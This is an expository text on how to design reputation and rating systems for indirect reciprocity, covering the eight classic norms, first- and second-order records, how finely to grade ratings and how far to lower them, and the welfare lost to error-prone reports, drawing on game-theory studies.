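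The eight rules agree on most cases, as *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) sets out. In gift-giving game terms, a server should help a client rated 1. It gets a 1 for helping and a 0 for refusing, whatever its own rating was, so a server rated 0 can return to 1 by helping. A server rated 1 should refuse a client rated 0, and it keeps its 1 when it does.

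Three cases remain undecided, and the server's new rating in each can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 possible rules. The table shows the new rating in these cases under each rule, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The last two columns show the results of each rule in the example community when one report in five is wrong, recording a service as a refusal or a refusal as a service.

| Rule | Server 1 helps client 0 | Server 0 helps client 0 | Server 0 refuses client 0 | Strategy | Incentive | Welfare |
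|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 1 | 1 | 0 | FF/DF | 3.80 | 7.81 |
| L2, consistent standing | 0 | 1 | 0 | FF/DF | 3.62 | 7.67 |
| L3, simple standing | 1 | 1 | 1 | DF/DF | 4.32 | 7.63 |
| L4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | DF/DF | 4.42 | 7.59 |
| L5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | DF/DF | 4.21 | 7.43 |
| L6, stern judging | 0 | 0 | 1 | DF/DF | 4.32 | 7.38 |
| L7, staying | 1 | 0 | 0 | DF/DF | 4.95 | 7.41 |
| L8, judging | 0 | 0 | 0 | DF/DF | 4.92 | 7.09 |

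All eight pass the incentive test, which requires a value of at least 1. Two are already familiar. The update rule that compares the report with the recommendation gives stern judging with the strategy DF/DF and consistent standing with FF/DF.

Standing gives slightly higher welfare than either, because it protects Ann from one kind of false report. Under consistent standing, if Ann refuses Ben and the report wrongly shows that she helped him, she drops to 0. Under standing, she keeps her 1 whatever the report shows. The rule can safely leave this case unpunished, since Ann would lose 1 by helping Ben and gain nothing.

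With DF/DF, staying also sustains service up to a cost of 4.95, compared with 4.32 for stern judging. These limits equal the incentives because the rating gap does not depend on the cost of serving. Under staying, an agent rated 0 that meets another agent rated 0 remains at 0 whatever it does, so a bad rating lasts longer and agents have a stronger incentive to avoid one. Glynatsi and colleagues also found that staying tolerates the widest range of errors.

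They also showed that stern judging and simple standing are stable under exactly the same conditions, although evolutionary simulations have usually favoured stern judging. Their explanation is that players who depart from stern judging lose more on average than those who depart from simple standing. A designer who expects users to experiment may care about the size of this loss as well as the average payoff.

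Most tests of the eight rules assume that everyone sees the same rating, and disagreement among observers causes separate problems. The rules are still standard test cases. For example, *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a paper on learning agents, uses one strict and one lenient rule from the eight as opponents.

### When both partners act

Clark and colleagues asked how much of this context a society needs. In their model, two partners act at the same time, so each is both donor and recipient. In a two-sided version of the running example, each partner can give up 1 so that the other gains 10. If both help, each gains 9, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 10.

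This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once we divide all payoffs by 9, so that mutual help is worth 1, two numbers describe the game. The gain g is the extra payoff from defecting on a partner who cooperates. The loss l is how much less an agent gets by cooperating with a partner who defects than by defecting too. Here g = l = 1/9.

The population is infinite, and each agent survives to the next period with probability γ, which serves as the effective discount factor. Newcomers with blank records replace those who leave. Partners see only each other's records, which contain errors. There is no common starting date, so nobody can base their behaviour on how long the society has existed.

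Clark and colleagues look for steady states, in which the share of agents with each record stays constant. The shares depend on what agents do, and what agents want to do depends on the shares, so finding an equilibrium requires solving for both together. Their positive results apply in the limit where lives become very long and errors very rare. The model restricts the kind of information a record contains but not its length, so a record may be a complete list of an agent's past actions.

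### The folk theorem for second-order records

With second-order records, a community can sustain almost any behaviour that gives each agent more than its partner could hold it down to. The construction needs only a few labels. For the prisoner's dilemma, it works as follows:

1. Everyone starts in good standing. Two agents in good standing cooperate with each other.
2. If either partner is in bad standing, both defect.
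3. An agent in good standing falls into bad standing if the record of its encounter shows anything other than mutual cooperation or mutual defection.
4. An agent in bad standing returns to good standing after its record shows M rounds of mutual defection.

Ann can now punish Ben without losing her standing. Ben also defects, because he is in bad standing, so the record shows mutual defection. If she had defected on a partner in good standing, that partner would have cooperated, and the record would show it. The update rule can therefore use Ben's action in place of his rating.

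To deter defection, M must be large enough that an agent loses more from M rounds without cooperation than it can gain by deviating once. In the two-sided example, this requires 9M > 1, so a single round is enough. M must also be small compared with an agent's lifetime. As errors become rare, few agents enter bad standing and each leaves after about M periods, so almost everyone is in good standing at any time.

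The example community is far from this limit, so the construction is much less useful for it. Suppose errors swap each of the two recorded actions independently with probability 0.2, and M = 1. The protocol passes the incentive test, but an obedient agent in good standing falls into bad standing 32 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of agents are in good standing, and because cooperation requires two agents in good standing to meet, welfare is only 4.43.

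A milder second-order rule lowers an agent's rating only if the record shows the agent defecting on a partner who cooperated, and restores it after one period in any case. This raises the share of agents in good standing to 87 per cent and welfare to 6.88. Defecting on a cooperative partner still brings an expected loss of 2.44 for a gain of 1, so no agent wants to do it.

The M-round construction can require partners in bad standing to do something they would both rather avoid. Clark and colleagues therefore also consider coordination-proof equilibria, in which two partners never play one equilibrium of their encounter when another would leave both better off, counting the effect on their future records. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is still possible in these equilibria, but the proof uses permanent punishment, which leaves few agents in good standing when lives are long. If agents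 live for 1,000 periods on average and errors put 1 per cent of them in bad standing each period, only about 9 per cent are in good standing at any time.

Threading limits the effect of errors by dividing time into separate strands. With 100 strands, an agent's behaviour in period 250 depends only on the records from periods 150 and 50. An error then affects one period in a hundred, and the share in good standing rises to about 91 per cent, but each agent needs 100 ratings instead of one.

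Second-order records work only if partners act without seeing each other's move. Suppose Ben is in bad standing but can act first, and he helps Ann. Her new rating then depends on how she responds to his help, not on his standing, so she wants to help him in return. Agents in bad standing can escape punishment this way, which removes the threat that sustained cooperation. With interdependent records, the same strategies work whatever the order of moves.

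### What first-order records can sustain

If the record shows only an agent's own actions, whether the agent will treat cooperative and defecting partners differently depends on how g compares with l. Let W be the value to an agent of having its record show cooperation instead of defection this period, after allowing for errors. The agent will cooperate with a cooperative partner if W > g and defect on a defecting partner if W < l. W is the same in both encounters because the partner's action doesn't affect the agent's next record. The agent will therefore do both only if g < W < l.

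If g ≥ l, no such W exists. Each agent then either always cooperates or always defects, whatever its partner's record, so nobody has a reason to protect their own record. Clark and colleagues prove that the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to defect.

This rules out a first-order record in the two-sided example, because helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, so W would have to be both above and below 1/9. Most work on indirect reciprocity has used games of this kind, so the difficulties it has found with first-order records come partly from the choice of game.

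In other games, cooperating is cheaper when the partner cooperates too. A bird that mobs a predator runs less risk if others join in. In such cases l exceeds g, and first-order records may be enough. Requiring equilibria to be both strict and coordination-proof, Clark and colleagues find the following:

| Condition on the game | Cooperation with first-order records, long lives and rare errors |
|---|---|
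| g ≥ l | None |
| l > g and g < 1 | Almost everyone cooperates |
| l > g + g² and g ≥ 1 | Almost everyone cooperates |
| g < l ≤ g + g² and g ≥ 1 | None |

The last two rows come from a limit on how many agents can cooperate unconditionally. A supercooperator is an agent whose record requires it to cooperate with everyone, including partners who will defect. Let μₛ be the share of supercooperators and μₚ the share of agents who cooperate only with partners who will cooperate. Agents who always defect earn 1 + g from each supercooperator and nothing from anyone else. If μₛ(1 + g) reached 1, newcomers would do best by always defecting, so μₛ must stay below 1/(1 + g).

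The incentive to cooperate also requires μₚ + μₛ(l − g) > g. When g is at least 1, some supercooperators are necessary, because μₚ is a share of the population and cannot exceed 1. The other condition limits their share, and the two conditions together require l > g + g². With g = 1.5, for example, l must exceed 3.75.

Agents who let others exploit them can help sustain cooperation. In the strategy that Clark and colleagues construct, agents start as defectors. After a certain number of recorded defections they cooperate with cooperative partners, after more they become supercooperators, who cooperate even with defectors, and after one more they defect forever. Supercooperators are willing to cooperate with defectors because they are close to the final threshold and have the most to lose from another recorded defection. They therefore collect recorded defections more slowly, so fewer agents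 end up as permanent defectors.

### A simpler trigger and its price

These strategies are complicated, and they use the dates of past actions as well as their number. In *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* (2020), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky study a strategy simple enough for a platform to explain in a sentence. Each agent's record counts its defections. A record is good if the count is below K, and two agents cooperate if and only if both have good records. When an agent cooperates, an error still adds a defection to its record with probability ε.

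This tolerant trigger strategy is first-order, so an agent also gets a mark for defecting on a partner with a bad record. When agents live long and rarely make errors, it can sustain cooperation only if g < l/(1 + l). The condition follows from considering agents at opposite ends of the count.

Let μ be the share of agents with good records. An agent one mark away from a bad record keeps its good record only as long as it meets partners with good records, so it can expect μ + μ² + μ³ + …, or μ/(1 − μ), further rounds of cooperation, each worth 1. If this exceeded l, the agent would cooperate with a partner who has a bad record to save its own, and the punishment would fail. So μ must be below l/(1 + l).

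A newcomer has the opposite temptation, since one mark does it little harm. It earns μ per period now but only μ² on average over its life, because it will eventually have a bad record. It collects marks at a rate of about 1 − μ, so each mark lowers its payoff by (μ − μ²)/(1 − μ) = μ. The newcomer will cooperate only if μ exceeds g. The share of agents with good records, μ, must therefore lie between g and l/(1 + l).

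*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) gives the example of g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, where the share of cooperators can reach 2.5/3.5, or 71 per cent, in the limit. Cooperation happens only when two cooperators meet, in 51 per cent of encounters, so about half of the possible gains are lost even with almost no errors. A second-order record avoids this loss because agents get no marks for punishing others. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky show in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, I* (2019) that counting marks on such a record leads almost everyone to cooperate in the limit.

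In the two-sided running example, l/(1 + l) is 0.1 and g is 0.111, so the tolerant trigger fails, as the general result requires. Raising the cost of help when the partner defects from 1 to 2 would increase l only to 2/9, and at most 18 per cent of agents could then have good records.

Under this strategy, a community whose records start out better than in its most cooperative steady state settles into that state. But with a survival probability of 0.8, an error rate of 0.02 and K = 2, there are three steady states, and communities that start with bad enough records settle permanently in the least cooperative one. An operator launching the protocol should therefore give existing users clean records rather than import old complaints.

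### Walking away from a bad partner

First-order records are difficult to use because the punishment, defecting, is also the offence. This problem disappears if agents can punish in a way that nobody would use to take advantage of a good partner. Clark and colleagues call this an unprofitable punishment, and the simplest example is leaving.

Suppose agents in the two-sided example can decline the encounter, in which case both get 0. No one gains by leaving a cooperative partner, since that means giving up 9, but leaving a partner with a bad record avoids being exploited. The record therefore only needs to count defections, not departures, so Ann can leave Ben without damaging her rating. When agents can leave, first-order records sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, in the limit of long lives and rare errors. If an agent gets the same payoff from leaving as from being left, the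 result still holds, but the equilibrium is no longer strict.

Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, found the same contrast in an evolutionary model. When players were paired at random, image scoring led to cycles of cooperation and defection. When players could choose whom in their group to help, or help nobody, cooperation was almost complete.

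The option to leave does not help in the original gift-giving game, where one agent serves and the other receives. A server that leaves avoids the effort of serving, which is the temptation the protocol has to deter. The option works when both sides want the encounter to go ahead.

It also helps if only one side can cheat. When buyers choose sellers, a seller may ship poor goods, but the buyer has no comparable temptation. Buyers can then deal only with sellers whose count of bad reports is below some limit. They need no reward for avoiding a bad seller, and nobody has to rate them for it. Clark and colleagues show that first-order records can always support the efficient outcome in such markets. This is one reason eBay's simple seller score can work, although the gift-giving community, where everyone takes both roles, needs more than such a score.

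### What context asks of the record keeper

First-order records are easier to collect honestly. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent asked only how its partner behaved has no reason to lie, because the answer does not affect its own record. With a second-order record, Ann's report of Ben's behaviour may decide whether her own refusal was justified, which can give her a reason to lie. An interdependent record avoids this conflict if the operator looks up Ben's rating instead of asking Ann.

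Clark and colleagues make a stronger objection to standing in their work on simple records. Judging one refusal requires knowing the whole chain of earlier refusals behind it. This is a serious obstacle in a village that relies on gossip, but a platform that stores current ratings needs only one extra piece of information per encounter. The platform's past mistakes also don't spread. If a false report gives Ben a 0, Ann sees that 0 and the update rule uses the same 0, so she keeps her rating when she refuses him.

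There is less reason to expect people to supply the context themselves. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors from 0 to 100. Participants lowered a donor's rating by about 16 points more for refusing a recipient with a good reputation than for refusing one with a bad reputation, so they did consider context. However, they judged justified refusals as neutral rather than good, and when asked whom they would help, they favoured donors who had refused good recipients over donors who had refused bad ones. In earlier experiments that Tateishi and Imada review, Milinski and colleagues found no sign that people used context. Ule and colleagues found that conditional cooperators who considered only the recipient's own actions outnumbered those who also considered the context of those actions by about two to one.

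A designer should therefore ask users what happened and leave the judgement to the update rule. Ben can report whether Ann served him without judging whether he deserved service. If he gives a star rating instead, he may include that judgement, and he is likely to favour himself.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on who can cheat, whether agents can leave, and what each partner knows when it acts. A designer can go through the cases in this order and stop at the first that applies:

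1. **Only one side can gain by cheating.** Keep a first-order record of that side, and let the other side avoid agents with bad records.
2. **Both sides can cheat, but either can leave, and leaving a good partner costs more than it saves.** Keep a first-order record of cheating, and do not count departures.
3. **Both sides must deal with each other and act at the same time.** Keep a second-order record if reports cover both actions. Lower an agent's rating only for defecting on a partner who cooperated.
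4. **One side acts at the other's request, or one partner can respond to the other's move.** Keep an interdependent record, which means storing the partner's rating alongside each report.

If the operator cannot obtain the information that the third or fourth case requires, a first-order record may still work when l exceeds g by enough. Takahashi showed that agents who see a partner's entire list of past actions can do more, but this requires a much longer record. The gift-giving community belongs to the fourth case, so its operator should store the client's rating with each report. When the cost is 1 and one report in five is wrong, the operator should use the standing rule.

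## Choosing the number of ratings and the length of punishment

With two ratings, one bad report drops an agent to the lowest rating and one good report restores it. More ratings allow intermediate punishments, and the designer then chooses the top rating, L, and the drop, M. Ratings run from 0 to L, and an agent falls M steps when its reported action doesn't match the recommendation. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, a matching report raises the rating by one step until it reaches L, which is also where newcomers start. They compare the scheme to credit ratings and to the risk classes that car insurers use.

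Suppose L = 3. If M = 3, one bad report drops an agent's rating from 3 to 0, and the agent needs three good reports in a row to return to 3. If M = 1, the rating drops to 2 and returns to 3 after one good report.

### A longer climb back

Extra ratings make longer punishments possible. If servers serve only clients with the top rating, and a bad report always sends an agent to rating 0, that agent goes without service for at least L periods. The table shows the effect in the example community if everyone obeys. The incentive must still be at least 1.

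| Top rating L | Agents at the top | Welfare | Incentive for a server rated L | Incentive for a server rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 7.38 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 69% | 6.21 | 6.81 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 60% | 5.37 | 8.24 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 53% | 4.77 | 9.07 | 0.83 |

When it takes longer to climb back to the top rating, agents there have more to lose and so a stronger incentive to cooperate. But welfare falls, because false reports affect one agent in five every period, and each of those agents spends longer at the bottom.

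The last column shows that a longer punishment also gives agents at 0 less reason to serve. A good report moves them one step closer to receiving service, but service is still several periods away, and before then they may leave or another false report may send them back to the start. With five ratings, agents at 0 no longer find it worthwhile to serve, so the protocol fails even though its punishment is the longest in the table.

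### How far a bad report should push an agent down

A designer can also keep the ratings and shorten the fall. Take four ratings, so L = 3, and let servers refuse only clients rated 0:

| Drop M | Agents rated 0 | Welfare if obeyed | Weakest incentive | Sustainable at c = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 8.93 | 0.11 | No |
| 2 | 6.1% | 8.45 | 1.03 | Yes |
| 3 | 18% | 7.38 | 4.32 | Yes |

With M = 1, a server rated 3 needs at least three bad reports before anyone refuses to serve it. Refusing one more request hardly affects it, so it would rather keep the unit it would give up by serving. With M = 3, it goes without service for a period after its first bad report, even if that report is false.

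As in the two-rating protocol with the same strategy, the highest cost a rating drop can support equals the weakest incentive under that drop. The designer should use the smallest drop that supports the actual cost, and this drop grows with the cost.

Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they also let the recommended strategy vary. With L = 3, the best M rises from 1 to 2 to 3 as the cost rises, until no cooperation is possible. But when each M is paired with its own best strategy, a larger drop no longer always lowers welfare, because it can make a more generous strategy sustainable.

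M can only be a whole number, so adjusting it can be too coarse. Zhang and colleagues mention random punishment, which allows finer adjustment. After a bad report, the agent falls to 0 with probability q and otherwise keeps its rating. They study M instead, but with two ratings the calculation for random punishment is simple. If all servers refuse clients rated 0, the share of agents rated 0 is 0.18q/(0.82 + 0.18q), and the incentive for a server rated 1 is 4.32q/(0.856 + 0.144q). Setting q = 1 gives the earlier values of 18 per cent and 4.32. At q = 0.25, only 5.2 per cent of agents are rated 0, the incentive is still 1.21, and welfare rises from 7.38 to 8.53. The lowest q that passes the test is about 0.205, which gives welfare of 8.61.

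One drawback of a lottery is that two members with the same bad report can get different treatment, and the operator has to convince both that the draw was fair.

### What a third rating adds

Zhang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that the best attainable welfare never falls as the top rating L grows. The designer can take the best protocol with top rating L, add a rating L + 1, and tell everyone to treat it exactly like L. Nobody's payoff changes, so the old welfare is still attainable, and the extra rating may allow a better protocol.

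The proposition covers schemes in which every bad report resets an agent's rating to 0 and the designer chooses the strategy again for each number of ratings. If the strategy stays fixed, adding ratings can lower welfare. When servers serve every client rated at least as high as themselves, welfare in the example community falls from 7.67 with two ratings to 6.87 with three and 6.36 with four.

With three ratings and M = 2, 18 per cent of agents hold a 0, 13 per cent hold a 1 and 69 per cent hold a 2. In the mildest strategy that can work, servers with one particular rating refuse clients with one particular rating. The refused clients must be those rated 0, since refusing clients with a higher rating would make a 0 worth more than a 1. Refusal lowers welfare least when the servers rated 1 carry it out, because they are the rarest. They then refuse in 2.3 per cent of all matches, and welfare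 is 8.79 out of 9.

This strategy fails in the example community, with an incentive of 0.52. A client rated 0 meets a server rated 1 only 13 per cent of the time, so a rating of 0 is too weak a punishment. In the notation of the two-rating protocol, the strategy is sustainable only if c/b is at most kη₁/(1 + βkη₁), or about 0.054, where k = δ(1 − 2ε) = 0.432 and η₁ is the share of agents rated 1.

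At higher costs, more servers have to refuse clients rated 0. Everyone else still gets service from everybody, so the best strategy differs only in who does the refusing:

| Servers who refuse clients rated 0 | Best when c/b is | Share of maximum welfare | Best two-rating protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 | up to 0.054 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Rated 0 | 0.054 to 0.072 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Rated 0 or 1 | 0.072 to 0.119 | 94.4% | 85.2% |
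| Rated 2 | 0.119 to 0.312 | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 0.312 to 0.384 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| All | 0.384 to 0.432 | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Zhang and colleagues list a seventh strategy, in which servers rated 0 or 2 refuse. With these parameters it is never the best, because the strategy in which servers rated 1 or 2 refuse gives higher welfare and can be sustained up to a higher cost.

A third rating helps a lot in one range of costs and little or not at all elsewhere. The example community, with c/b = 0.1, is in that range. Its best protocol gives 7.67 with two ratings and 8.50 with three. With two ratings, the designer can make either the 18 per cent of servers rated 0 refuse service, which is too few to deter anyone, or the 82 per cent rated 1, which is far more than necessary. With three ratings, a group of 31 per cent can refuse instead, which brings the incentive to 1.21.

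Adding a third rating does not raise the highest service cost that the protocol can support, which stays at 43.2 per cent of the benefit. Proposition 5 explains that this is because the weakest incentive is largest when everybody refuses clients rated 0, and that strategy produces a gap of b however many ratings there are above 0. For a community like this one, the proposition assumes, among other things, that serving costs less than about a quarter of the benefit, but the 43.2 per cent limit holds here anyway. Plots by Zhang and colleagues show that in other communities more ratings can let cooperation survive somewhat more turnover and error, but never let it survive with less patient members.

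### The cost of searching, and where the gains end

A strategy for L + 1 ratings has (L + 1)² entries, so there are 2 to the power (L + 1)² possible strategies. That is 65,536 strategies for four ratings, 33.6 million for five and about 69 billion for six, and a designer who also wants to choose M must repeat the search for each value. Zhang and colleagues stopped at four ratings for this reason. Checking a strategy involves only a small set of linear equations, so a modern laptop could search all the strategies for five ratings, but six would be much harder.

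Their Proposition 3 shows that, in the best strategy, servers with the lowest or highest rating serve top-rated clients if they serve anyone. Servers in between do the same under a condition on cost, patience, turnover and errors, which the example community meets when L = 2. This settles the last column of the matrix and leaves 64 of the 512 strategies for three ratings to test, plus those in which some group of servers serves nobody.

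A shortcut works even better when providing service takes little effort. Welfare depends only on the share of matches that end in a refusal, so a designer can sort the strategies by that share and test them from lowest to highest. The first one that passes the incentive test is the best. With four ratings and M = 3, the example community gets its best result when only servers rated 0 and 2 refuse service, and only to clients rated 0. Welfare is 8.56, against 8.50 with three ratings, and the incentive is only 1.08.

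If bad reports always send agents to 0, adding more ratings could not raise welfare much. An agent rated 0 serves only if being rated 1 is worth at least 2.31 more to it than being rated 0. Lighter duties can account for at most 0.18 of that difference, because better-rated servers can usefully refuse only clients rated 0, who make up 18 per cent of the community. The other 2.13 must come from lost service, so clients rated 0 must be refused at least 21 per cent of the time. At least 3.8 per cent of all requests therefore go unanswered, and welfare cannot exceed about 8.65 however many ratings there are.

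### How much of the past a rating should cover

Ratings with more steps usually reflect more of an agent's past, but research on online sellers gives reasons to doubt that this longer memory is what improves them.

In the one-seller market that Dellarocas studied, buyers bid for an item, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the seller then decides whether to make an effort. The buyer rates the result as good or bad. The site publishes only the number of bad ratings among the last N, and each new rating replaces one drawn at random from that window. In the best equilibrium for the seller, the seller always makes an effort when it has no bad ratings. Each bad rating lowers the probability of effort by the same amount, and buyers lower their bids to match.

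If buyers value a good item highly enough relative to the cost of effort, the seller's highest attainable payoff is the same for every N, including N = 1, where the profile shows only the latest rating. It is also the same if the site publishes every rating the seller ever received.

Suppose buyers value a good item at 10, effort costs 1 and guarantees a good item, the seller's discount factor is 0.72, and one rating in five is wrong. With N = 1, buyers who see a bad rating expect effort with 77 per cent probability and bid 7.69 instead of 10. The seller loses 2.31, which is exactly the rating gap that deters a refusal in the example community. With N = 10, each bad rating lowers bids by only 0.81 but stays on the profile for ten periods on average, so the total discounted loss is again 2.31.

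A longer window spreads the same punishment over more time. The punishment cannot be smaller, because the threat has to outweigh the cost of effort, and honest sellers are still punished because they receive false ratings one period in five. With either window, an honest seller loses 0.33 per period and earns 8.67 instead of 9.

Very long windows can fail. The required ratio of value to cost rises with N, and with these numbers the result holds only up to N = 12. Beyond that, the required punishment would mean that a seller with only bad ratings makes an effort with a negative probability, which is impossible.

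The 2005 journal article on the same model, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, again concludes that the length of the summarised history does not affect the maximum efficiency. It also extends the analysis to several sellers offering identical goods at the same time, where the results hold approximately if there are many buyers.

### When buyers also learn who the seller is

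The seller in Dellarocas's model has no hidden qualities, so buyers learn nothing lasting from the record. In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011), buyers initially think the seller may be a committed type, who behaves the same way every period, regardless of temptation. An ordinary seller can profit from this belief by imitating the committed type. The benchmark is the Stackelberg payoff, which the seller would earn if it could publicly commit to the behaviour most profitable for it.

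Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that a seller's reputation of this kind does not last forever if buyers see all past signals. Each signal is noisy, but buyers eventually see enough of them to work out which type of seller they face. An ordinary seller can then no longer exploit their doubt, so it has no reason to go on imitating the other type.

In Ekmekci's model, a central rater sees all the signals and shows buyers only one of finitely many ratings. With a suitable rating system, there is an equilibrium in which the seller earns almost its Stackelberg payoff after every possible history. Because the rating discards most of what the rater knows, buyers never become certain of the seller's type, so the seller always has a reputation worth protecting. Ekmekci also shows that without the committed type, hiding information cannot raise the attainable payoffs, which agrees with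 Dellarocas. Buyers do not automatically receive the gains, though other finite rating systems in the same model raise the payoffs of almost all buyers at the seller's expense.

Hiding past behavior can also do harm. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz study a long-lived player whose partners each stay briefly and see only its last K actions. An opportunist can clean its record by behaving well until its last bad action drops out of view. Partners who can still see that action know the player is an opportunist, but they trust it more and more because they expect it to keep behaving well while its record improves. The harm falls on later partners, who see only the clean record. Liu and Skrzypacz call these episodes reputation bubbles.

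A fixed window is riskier than a rating if dishonest types exist, because an opportunist knows exactly when its record becomes clean. In a rating protocol, an agent can also return to the top rating and then cheat, but the incentive test compares the gain from cheating with the loss at every rating, including the highest.

Suppose now that nobody knows how good a worker is, the worker's ability drifts over time, and the market pays whatever it expects the worker to produce, given a published rating. The worker then makes an effort only to look more able later. The rating that motivates the most effort is the sum of two weighted averages of past results, whose weights fade at different speeds. One average tracks the rater's estimate of ability, because pay would not respond to a rating that carried no information about ability. The other fades at a rate that depends on the worker's patience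 and strengthens the reward for effort. The rater has to keep two running numbers, since the next rating can't be calculated from the last rating and the newest result alone.

Some of these differences come from who does the punishing. Dellarocas's buyers can lower their bids by any amount, so a single rating is enough to produce a punishment of exactly the right size. In the gift-giving community, everyone is long-lived and a server can only serve or refuse, so punishments can take only certain sizes, and additional ratings help by adding sizes in between. The random drop supports this explanation. It adds no memory, since there are still two ratings, but it lets the designer fine-tune the punishment and yields 8.61, more than four ratings with certain drops.

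The rest of the difference comes from the record's purpose. The gift-giving community has no hidden types, so the designer can choose L and M based only on incentives. If members differ in honesty or skill, the length of the record also determines what others can learn about them, and the advice from the one-seller models becomes relevant.

### A procedure for choosing L and M

Most designers can settle the matter in a few steps, shown here with the example community:

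1. Find the best two-rating protocol and its incentive. If service is too expensive even when all servers refuse clients rated 0, adding ratings will rarely help. It is better to make reports more accurate, lower the cost of serving or keep members for longer.
2. Compare the incentive with the cost. Here it is 3.62 against a cost of 1, while the next milder strategy reaches only 0.70. A protocol with that much slack next to one that fails is the case where finer punishment pays. If the chosen strategy passes only narrowly, keep two ratings.
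3. Try a random drop first if users will accept one, since it needs no new ratings. Otherwise add a third rating, refuse only clients rated 0, and test the possible groups of refusing servers in order of how few matches they affect. If the drop is larger than the incentives require, reduce M.
4. Add another rating only if the gain is worth having. The third rating adds 0.83 to welfare and the fourth adds 0.06, so this community should stop at three.
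5. Test the result at both ends of the plausible range for each parameter, because every improvement has used up some slack.

More accurate reporting can make a protocol fail. If only one report in ten were wrong, the three-rating protocol would fail, with an incentive of 0.85, because fewer agents would be rated 0 or 1, leaving too few servers to refuse service. The two-rating protocol would pass at 5.29, and the one-in-four random drop, with all servers refusing clients rated 0, would pass at 1.52. An operator who improves its reporting should therefore recompute the strategy before using the new reports.

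## Keeping welfare high when reports contain errors

The best two-rating protocol leaves the example community 1.33 short of the maximum welfare of 9, because servers refuse clients who are rated 0 only due to a false report. Finer ratings and random drops recover part of the loss. The milder the punishment that still deters anyone from refusing, the more of the remaining loss a designer can recover.

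### The smallest punishment that works

Suppose a bad report reduces the present value of a server's future payoffs by L. By the incentive test, servers obey only if (1 − 2ε)L ≥ c. An obedient server still receives a bad report with probability ε, so it expects to lose at least εc/(1 − 2ε) for every request it serves.

With c = 1, this minimum is 0.125 when one report in ten is wrong, 0.33 when one in five is wrong, and 2 when two in five are wrong. It does not depend on how patient the agents are.

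Under the example community's best two-rating protocol, a server loses 0.72 × 8.38 = 6.03 from a bad report, although a loss of 1.67 would be enough. An obedient server therefore expects to lose 1.21 per period to false reports, instead of 0.33 under the minimum punishment. A better protocol would keep punishments closer to the minimum and choose ones that let somebody else gain when an agent loses, so that the community loses less overall.

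### Three plans announced by a platform

Xiao and van der Schaar build a protocol around both ideas. Most earlier guarantees of high welfare hold only as the error rate approaches zero, and they wanted one for error rates that stay where they are. Their community has N agents who never leave, so δ measures patience alone. Ratings are still 0 or 1. At the start of each period the platform announces how many agents hold each rating, but not which agents, and recommends one of three plans:

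| Plan | Whom a server helps | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Serve-all | Everyone | FF/FF |
| Fair | Clients rated at least as high as itself | FF/DF |
| Serve-none | Nobody | DD/DD |

The fair plan is the strategy that was best for two ratings in the example community. The platform can now switch between plans.

A report counts as bad only if it shows less service than the plan recommended. A server that refuses a client on the platform's advice therefore cannot receive a bad report, which resembles the standing rule. Four probabilities describe the update:

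- **p₁⁺:** an agent rated 1 keeps its 1 after a good report.
- **p₁⁻:** an agent rated 1 drops to 0 after a bad report.
- **p₀⁺:** an agent rated 0 rises to 1 after a good report.
- **p₀⁻:** an agent rated 0 stays at 0 after a bad report.

A strategy is stationary if the plan depends only on how many agents currently hold each rating, and nonstationary if the plan also depends on earlier periods. For both kinds, Xiao and van der Schaar require that obeying is best for every agent after every possible history and from any starting ratings.

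### The price of stationary strategies

The price of stationarity measures how much stationary strategies lose. It is the share of b − c that the best stationary strategy reaches as δ approaches 1, so a higher value is better, despite the name.

They computed it by brute force for five agents with b = 3, c = 1 and one report in ten wrong. Each of the four update probabilities ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 update rules. The number of agents rated 1 can be anything from 0 to 5, and a stationary strategy picks one of the three plans for each of these six cases, so there are 3⁶ = 729 strategies for every rule. For each combination of rule and strategy, a set of linear equations gives the value of holding each rating in each case, and a set of inequalities shows whether any agent gains by deviating.

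| Discount factor δ | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best welfare found, as a share of b − c | 0.690 | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Smallest workable p₁⁻ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Welfare levels off at 0.72. In the search, the smallest workable p₁⁻, the chance of losing a rating, stopped falling at 0.3, even for very patient agents (δ = 0.99999). A smaller chance would have left fewer agents with a 0. Xiao and van der Schaar conclude that at any time some agents hold a 0 by mistake, and that a stationary strategy punishes them every time.

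Stationary strategies can achieve more than 0.72 of the optimum, though. The 729 strategies include recommending the fair plan in every period, and the 14,641 rules include setting all four probabilities to 1. Under this combination, about 9 per cent of agents have a reputation of 0 and servers refuse about 8 per cent of requests, so welfare is about 0.92 of the optimum. Agents obey once δ exceeds about 0.45. At δ = 0.9, lowering p₁⁻ to 0.5 raises welfare to about 0.95, compared with 0.715 in the table. It is unclear why the search missed these cases. Errors do reduce welfare under stationary strategies, but in this community the loss is closer to 5 per cent than to 28.

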